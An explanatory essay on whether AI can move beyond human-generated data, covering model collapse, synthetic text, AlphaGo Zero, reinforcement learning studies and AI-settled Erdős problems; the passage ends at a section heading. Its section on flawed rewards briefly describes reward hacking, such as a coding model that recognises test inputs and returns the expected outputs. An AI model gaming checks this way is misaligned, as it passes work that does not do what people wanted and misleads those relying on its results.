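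Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease, and neither would any model trained on its output. Researchers call this process model collapse, in which rare subjects disappear one after another while common ones survive.

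Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each model in a series learns from the previous model's output. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) summarises their 2024 paper as showing that successive training on synthetic data erodes the tail of the distribution, where the rare cases are. Villalobos and colleagues describe the resulting text as increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Losing these rare cases would be a serious problem for a system meant to preserve human knowledge, because much specialist knowledge is rare in the training text.

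Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the example, the one real document about the disease would then stay in every training set. Its influence could still shrink, because after nine rounds of adding 1,000 synthetic documents that never mentioned the disease, it would be one document among 10,000.

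Kim and colleagues criticised the comparisons behind that reply because they didn't match compute or data across the alternatives, but their own 2025 experiment supports its conclusion. They had a model with 300 million parameters write text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same design on the mixture. The new model clearly outperformed the first. They ran only one round, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after ten rounds.

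Developers can keep the human text they already have, so they are unlikely to replace it all with model output. A more practical worry is that new web pages may come from models. DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse.

### What does synthetic text add?

Much recent synthetic data consists of existing pages that a model has rewritten. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the aim is to "preserve information while optimizing the presentation". If rewriting does only that, the new text contains no information that the source lacked, and any benefit comes from making the same content easier to learn.

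In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites to the originals lowered a small model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. Without the rewrites, the small model would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss. The gain levelled off at around 32 versions per document.

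Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the data saving to a factor of 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and had Llama explain how each piece led to the next, which raised the saving to a factor of 1.80. Even that would delay a shortage by only about eight months if demand for data grew by a factor of 2.4 each year.

Some of the benefit may come from Meta having trained Llama on far more than these documents. The method would then be partly distillation, and would help less if a developer had already used all the available text. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the benefit, because a student model five times as large gained more, not less, from the synthetic text. They also cite an experiment in which the same Llama model improved on a test of factual knowledge by training on its own rephrasings.

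The self-taught model from 2025 is a cleaner test because its teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so no outside facts could have reached the student. Its loss still fell. One explanation is that learning from a teacher works like a small ensemble, which fits the later finding that ensembles of self-taught models ended up no better than ensembles of ordinary ones. Rewriting by Llama did improve the ensembles, so it must add something else, which could be Llama's knowledge or a benefit of the rewriting itself. The group couldn't separate the two because training a capable enough rewriting model from scratch would have cost too much.

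Rewriting can therefore help a model learn more of what people have recorded, but it can't supply an observation that nobody made. The explanations between the pieces of a document come closest to adding something new, since they may state a reason that the author left out. This method doesn't check whether the reason is right, whereas in mathematics or programming a verifier can often test a model's answers.

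### Would a data shortage stop AI from improving itself?

Forethought argues that data shortages would slow a "software intelligence explosion" but not stop it. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without more chips.

Forethought accepts that a shortage of data may delay the first stage, in which AI systems become as good as human researchers. The web has plenty of code but much less material that shows good judgement about what to investigate. Once AI systems are that good, Forethought expects the quantity of data to matter little, because better software needs less data for the same performance and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

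Quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts' knowledge. To go beyond the best experts, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking for longer. They would also face what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. No such material will exist when an AI system invents a replacement, so a model that needs many examples will struggle to use the new method well.

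Forethought expects these difficulties to make each step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

The conclusion depends on that proportion staying fairly constant. If the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long instead, each would last 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought offers no measurements that rule this out, though better AI systems should also be better at producing data.

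After the intelligence explosion, AI systems would still have to learn everyone else's job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras. Within four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Some companies would refuse to share knowledge that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought thinks that high prices or exclusive deals, in which the trained AI works only for the company that supplied the data, could persuade them. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

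The weakest step is assuming that AI will by then need no more examples than a person does. If a person takes a year to learn a job, 300 years of recordings would be enough for an AI that needed 300 times as much experience. But Patel's comparison between people and language models gave a ratio of at least 50,000. At that ratio, 150,000 people would have to record themselves for four months, and many occupations have fewer workers than that. The ratio probably overstates the problem, because it is for learning from scratch.

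Forethought expects the explosion itself to produce a more efficient way of learning. It points out that learning methods often transfer between fields even when trained networks don't. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, used one method to learn both chess and Go, and the Transformer works on images and sound as well as text. This is a good reason to think an efficient method discovered on digital tasks would also work in other jobs, but it is much weaker evidence that AI systems would discover one in time.

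Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but Forethought is "overall unsure" whether training a model from scratch will match it. Forethought also hopes for progress in synthetic data, in learning from material a model reads while working, and in entirely new approaches. The 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated is much smaller than the 50,000-fold gap, and it assumed unlimited compute. Compute would be scarce in an explosion limited to existing chips.

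## Can learning by trial and reward go beyond human solutions?

Collecting more human text, or learning more from each page, can only bring a model closer to what people have recorded. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward a good attempt that nobody has thought of before. The clearest evidence that this can help a system surpass its human sources comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of it than the other.

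AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo Zero learned and compares it with a program trained on human games.

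### One network, two sources of games

The DeepMind group trained two networks of the same design for three days each. One learned from amateur games on KGS, an online Go server. The other learned only from games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, starting with random moves. The group then tested how well each network predicted the moves and winners of professional games.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
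|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting what a professional would do, but it was the weaker player. When the two played each other, the self-play version was winning within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that it was learning a different kind of strategy from the human one. (They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but the errors in their own table show the opposite.)

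After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The group then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it against earlier versions on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
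| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

A system that starts by learning from human games can still surpass human players. AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. The human games may have held Master back a little, but Master also used hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero didn't use, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gap came from the human games.

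### How a program can be its own teacher

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before playing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each point in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is how well the move has turned out in the simulations so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The total is the number of simulations that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant.

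Suppose c is 1 and the total is 100. The move the network rates most likely has P = 0.5, N = 80 and Q = 0.10, so its value is about 0.16. A rarely tried move has P = 0.1, N = 3 and Q = 0.05, so its value is 0.30, and the next simulation tries it. If this move keeps doing badly, its Q falls and the program drops it. If it does well, the program explores it further and may end up playing it, even though the network gave it a low probability.

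Search usually finds much stronger moves than the network does alone. In the final ratings, the network scored over 2,000 points higher with search than without it. Training therefore adjusts the network to match the search's output and to predict who won the game. A better network improves the next search, which then produces better games.

The network is still imitating a player, but that player improves whenever the network does, while a collection of human games stays only as good as the people who played them. Self-play also provides a well-matched opponent at every stage. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little about which of its moves were better than others.

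AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common human opening sequences and later played previously unknown variations more often. It also learned the game in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to use them only much later in training.

Producing the games took far more computation than learning from them. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. At roughly 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the program examined about 1.6 trillion positions to produce them, but it trained on only about 1.4 billion. Computation replaced human data here, which fits the scaling claim, but only a new training algorithm made this possible. Better network design also helped. With the same training games, a newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and merging two separate networks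 into one added about 600 more.

### What Go supplies

Few tasks suit learning by trial and reward as well as Go. The programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, so it could simulate any line of play without error. It needed about 0.4 seconds to choose each move. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need over 13 years to match the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days of training.

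Every game also has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so the program can learn from its first game, whereas on most tasks a learner that acts at random fails every time.

Even Go required a different scoring rule for training. The rules people use don't give a clear result if play stops before the boundaries between territories are settled, so Silver and colleagues used a rule that a computer can apply to any final position. This change was easy in Go, but there is no similar rule for scoring a legal argument or a theory in biology.

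### The case for an era of experience

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI in general should learn more as AlphaGo Zero did. They divide the field's recent history into three periods. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems but couldn't handle open-ended ones. In the era of human data, language models came to do a huge variety of tasks, but AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect the third, the era of experience, to combine this variety with the ability to discover knowledge.

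They largely agree that systems that only imitate people will level off. They think imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't achieve superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They say the knowledge extracted from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". Developers have already used most of the data that can improve a strong system, or soon will. Existing data also can't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people understand.

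Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they offer no measurements of this. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that public text will run out around 2028, but this doesn't settle whether progress is slowing, because text that can still improve a strong model is much scarcer than text in general. Silver and Sutton's point about new theorems is also weaker than it seems, because a new theorem can follow from axioms that people have already recorded.

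Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated 100 million formal proofs by working with a program that checks proofs, but it started with about 100,000 written by mathematicians.

Unlike a chatbot, the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would act on the world by running programs, operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. They would also plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and might find ways of thinking that work better than human language.

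The most important change is where rewards come from. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it bases the reward on a prediction, while someone who bakes the cake and says whether it tastes good bases it on the result. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on results a grounded reward. They argue that a system trained on experts' predictions can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate, whereas a grounded reward can show that the experts were wrong.

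They support this by imagining a system trained on the human reasoning of the past. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by the actions of spirits, and with data from 300 years ago, it would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved on from these ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments, and the two researchers think AI will have to do the same.

### What has come of the programme

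Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he sees language models as fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that teach themselves to a renewable fuel.

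In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. The company had no established commercial product at the time (Exame, *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing infrastructure, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had hired six people whom it calls cofounders, including four of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind.

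The company's plan is more radical than the essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin say that its "superlearner" will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. This is an ambition, described by people with a stake in its success, since Huang and Lin work for Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company.

Sutton has cofounded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, a system can't learn everything it needs in a simulation, the way AlphaGo Zero did, and will have to keep correcting itself in the real world.

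Investors and researchers take these ideas seriously, as the money and the hires show, but that isn't evidence that the ideas work. The best evidence that they do is still the results in games and formal mathematics from before the essay. There is much more evidence about a less ambitious approach, in which developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned from people.

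### Does training add abilities or only make them reliable?

Reasoning models succeed more often after reinforcement learning, but the training may only have made them reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. To test this, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem before and after training.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers draw n attempts from the model, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

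pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong) / (ways to choose any k attempts)

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. There are 120 ways to choose three of the attempts, and in 56 of them all three are wrong. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. In the invented example below, training makes a model very reliable on problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B, which it used to solve occasionally. The last three columns show averages over the two problems.

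| | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that this happens in real models. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

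The trained models also solved few problems that the originals couldn't. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, one original model found a right answer to 23. Its trained version did so for 19, all among those 23. In one part of a programming test, the original solved 23 problems and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the original hadn't.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training by trial and reward makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. This fits Cheng and colleagues' example of a model that used three programming strategies before training and only one afterwards. Distillation, in which a small model learned from DeepSeek's much stronger reasoning model R1, had a different effect. The small model solved more problems than its original version at every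 number of attempts Yue's team tested.

If the conclusion holds generally, it supports the claim that learning from human solutions will level off. A language model's range would come from pretraining on human text, and reinforcement learning would only help it use that range. A small model could expand its range by learning from a larger one, but the larger model's range would ultimately come from pretraining too.

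### How strong is the result?

A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. For example, if the answer is a whole number below 1,000, random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts at the hardest AIME problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for five of six such problems (they left out a seventh as unclear). The trained version did so for four of six.

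Even careful reading leaves room for doubt. In one attempt that the group prints as correct, the original model works out how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It uses the right formula and gets the right answer, 73, but it adds up one set of numbers to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another to 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancel out. The method was sound, so this doesn't overturn the result, but the model needed some luck. The results were similar in programming, where luck is a much smaller problem because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a random guess.

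The claim that training narrows a model's range is less certain. In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model using six reinforcement learning algorithms. They tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection as the training problems, and on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems.

| | Fresh problems, pass@1 | Fresh problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
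|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After training (six algorithms) | 23.8–28.1% | 67.0–69.7% | 73.5–75.6% | 96.4–97.4% |

With 256 attempts per problem, the models trained with three of the six algorithms solved slightly more of the fresh problems than the original model did, and all six solved slightly more of MATH500. The differences were small in either direction, at most about 17 problems. In this experiment, training more than doubled the chance of success on a single attempt but left the range of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts roughly unchanged.

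The range did shrink when one algorithm trained for longer. Between 150 and 450 training steps, pass@256 on the fresh problems fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Meanwhile, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the fresh ones. The model had only 2,000 problems to train on, and it seems to have been increasingly learning those particular problems. A larger and more varied set might have preserved more of its range.

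Some results suggest the opposite. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of the models they were trained from at every number of attempts up to 16. The paper takes this as a sign that they had acquired new reasoning abilities. The lead of a model with 1.5 billion parameters narrowed with more attempts, which the paper attributes to the model's limited capacity.

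But both sets of results could be right. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so a lead at 16 attempts doesn't rule out the originals catching up with more attempts. Their comparison is the better test of what a model could already do because it allows more attempts. It doesn't show what much longer training on more varied problems would achieve, a question they leave open. Giving the model 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of 8, improved its range slightly.

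Pass@k also depends on someone recognising the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, which is easy in a test with an answer key. A user with a new problem and no way of checking answers would get almost no use from a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts, but would find one that succeeds 60% of the time valuable. In practice, training that raises the success rate this much gives that user an ability they didn't have, even if pass@500 hardly changes.

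Calling an ability "already present" is also problematic. Before training, AlphaGo Zero played random legal moves, so it had a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, but nobody would say that it could already play superhuman Go. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would likewise eventually spell out any proof, but they reply that their models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number. This is a fair answer for the problems they tested, but it leaves open what happens to solutions that a model would find only once in a billion attempts without this training.

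These tests can show whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the original model, but not whether it goes beyond human solutions, because people had already solved every problem in them. Problems that nobody has solved are a better test of the claim that learning from human solutions will level off.

### Before the first success

A model learns nothing from a problem while all its attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 16 attempts have only a 1.6% chance of including a right answer, and at one in a billion, learning will almost certainly never start.

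Pretraining helps by making sensible attempts much more likely. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so training one from scratch would almost never produce a success to reward. But pretraining also limits what the model produces. Outputs very different from its typical ones are usually nonsense, so training makes them less likely, and the model stays within the range of ideas it started with.

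If Ineffable Intelligence does without pretraining, it will have to solve this problem another way. AlphaGo Zero could start from nothing because every game had a winner and the search kept trying neglected moves. A system that starts from nothing in chemistry would need goals easy enough to achieve early on, and someone or something would have to choose them.

Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the solution is one in ten billion. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 70%, the chance becomes about 2.8%, which is high enough to learn from. Reinforcement learning that only makes existing skills more reliable could therefore produce solutions the model would almost never have found before, provided the training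 problems get harder gradually enough. Yue and colleagues trained models on fixed collections of problems, which may not meet this condition.

### When the reward is missing or wrong

Most fields have nothing like Go's rules or a proof checker. A historian's interpretation, a company's strategy or a new school curriculum may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then people may disagree about why.

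Silver and Sutton think agents will have plenty of rewards to learn from once they can act in the world, because so much there can be measured, including profits, exam results, energy use and crop yields. But measurements take time, and they accept that a new drug will still need lengthy trials, which may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. Reinforcement learning should therefore advance much faster where a computer can check the results than where they have to be measured in the world.

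A reward can also be easy to measure but wrong, and a system that is good at maximising it may score well without doing what anyone wanted. For example, a programming model that can see its tests might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could take its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. A lower resting heart rate usually indicates fitness, but certain drugs also lower it without improving fitness, so training on heart rate alone would not favour exercise over the drugs.

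Even in mathematics, a verifier that checks only the final answer rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach it. In the study by Yue and colleagues, for two of the six hardest AIME problems the trained model solved, none of its correct answers had clearly valid reasoning behind them. A formal proof checker is much less likely to accept bad reasoning because it checks every step, but it can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

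To deal with flawed rewards, Silver and Sutton propose that the reward should adapt. The system would learn from measurements such as heart rate, while feedback from users would gradually change how much each measurement counts. If users showed signs of concern, developers could correct the reward before it did serious harm. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people change the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming those goals. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

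The proposal also makes human judgement part of the reward again. Users can easily say whether they slept better, but they are much less able to say whether a novel theory is true or a ten-year plan is wise. On such questions, their feedback could hold a system back as an expert's rating would. The problem is smaller where checking a solution is much easier for people than coming up with one.

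## Has AI levelled off, or found things people did not know?

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that nobody had solved. In earlier years, forecasters repeatedly expected progress to slow.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In *AI and Compute* (2022), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as the model that made neural networks popular in 2012. CSET argued that this rate of growth couldn't last because training was becoming too expensive, chips were scarce, and very large training runs were causing congestion in the data moving between processors. It expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular applications.

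CSET was right that growth in training compute would slow. The earlier 600,000-fold rise over eight years works out to about 5.3-fold a year, while compute rose about 24-fold, or 3.9-fold a year, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. But growth was still very fast, and both GPT-4 and Grok 4 are general-purpose language models rather than the specialised systems CSET had in mind.

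In a later report, CSET predicted sharply diminishing returns. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. Extending the curve, CSET projected about 80% for a billion-dollar model and only 90% for a trillion-dollar one. It pointed out that record pass rates were already higher than that, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

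Doubts arose again in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The reports mainly concerned the returns from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI had introduced o1, a reasoning model, two months earlier, and much of the progress that followed came from models of this kind.

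Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no levelling off since then. The best score rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to December 2024, and by about 25 points in the next 21 months, reaching 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A point on the index has no fixed meaning in everyday use, so the larger rise doesn't prove that AI's usefulness grew faster.

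These forecasts underestimated progress because each extrapolated the returns from one way of using compute, and developers then found another. The forecasts are weak evidence for or against the plateau claim because they concerned the resources needed for progress, not the limits of what people know.

### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but that is not enough to explain most of the rise.

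However, the writers of these problems already knew the answers. A perfect score shows that a system can match what people know on questions of this kind, not that it can go further. Scores also cannot rise above 100%, so a flat line at the top of a benchmark is no evidence that the systems have stopped improving. Only a solution to an open problem, one that nobody has solved, can show that a system has gone beyond what people know.

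Even then, someone has to check that the problem really is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing these problems, quickly objected. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. That was useful, but a system limited to past human solutions should be able to do the same.

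### Breeding better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, works on problems where a computer can score each solution. A person supplies a starting program and a verifier that scores its output. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to them. The verifier runs and scores the new versions, and the system adds the promising ones to its collection for the next round. The model's parameters stay the same, unlike in reward-based training, and the improvement builds up in the collection of programs.

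AlphaEvolve worked on the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The verifier only has to check the distances between the balls, so confirming the result doesn't require trusting the language model.

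Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. The system matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the results it matched may be the best possible. The improvements were new, but several, like the extra ball, were small gains over records set by people.

This method also leaves out most of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can score.

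### Sixty-eight open problems

A computer can check a proof too, if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom used Lean to build a test from Erdős's problems. In August 2026, 652 of them were still open on Bloom's website, and he picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting. This gave 68 conjectures (a few problems have more than one part). Each had to be important enough that a person who settled it could publish the result in a high-level journal.

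They were responding partly to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had complained that the evidence from AI companies fell short of a controlled study. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how much they spent, how much people helped, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

In this test, each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access, but it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

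Having to write everything in Lean may have lowered these scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on the unit distance problem, a question about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

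Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra settled five conjectures at least once when these attempts are included. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Linear algebra |
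| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Elementary, in repeated steps |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Three short elementary proofs |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | Short counting argument |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | The hardest of the five, in Bloom's opinion |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The ratio of the largest number to 2^n is 8/16 and 7/16 in these examples, and the lowest anyone had reached with large sets was about 0.22. Astra proved that the ratio can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough, so the conjecture is false.

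Problem 548, from 1962, is about graphs, which are points joined by lines. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every possible tree with k points, where n is at least k. (A tree is a connected graph without loops.) Astra's proof lists all the points in every possible order and counts the lines that run from the first point in each list. Each line has two ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! of the lists. If the graph has m lines, the total is therefore 2m(n − 1)!. A second argument shows that if the graph doesn't contain the tree, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. So:

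2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more lines than this must contain the tree. The proof counts the same thing in two ways, which is an old technique, and Bloom calls it "surprisingly short and elegant". Mathematicians had proved many special cases in the previous six decades without finding this proof.

These five results show that a current system can settle questions that people had worked on for decades, but it does so unevenly. Epoch AI tried 56 of the other conjectures two to five times each, 172 attempts in total, and none succeeded. These failures don't show whether the rest need ideas that Astra can't produce, proofs too long to formalise, or a larger budget.

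### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much compute as ChatGPT Pro does in three hours of thinking. If each group answered one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for about 9% of the problems.

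That isn't a 9% success rate, because not all the claims are proven. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

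Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell whether the successes share some feature, such as needing only methods that were already common in their field.

The strongest independent evidence about the release comes from Bloom's list, because he chose its 68 conjectures before seeing the manuscripts. People and AI systems had settled 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), up from the five that Epoch AI had reported on 1 September. OpenAI's release settled many of the 17 at once, so at least some of its results are ones that a specialist had judged important in advance. The increase can't show how much the models improved, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts its model made at each conjecture or what they cost in total.

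### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

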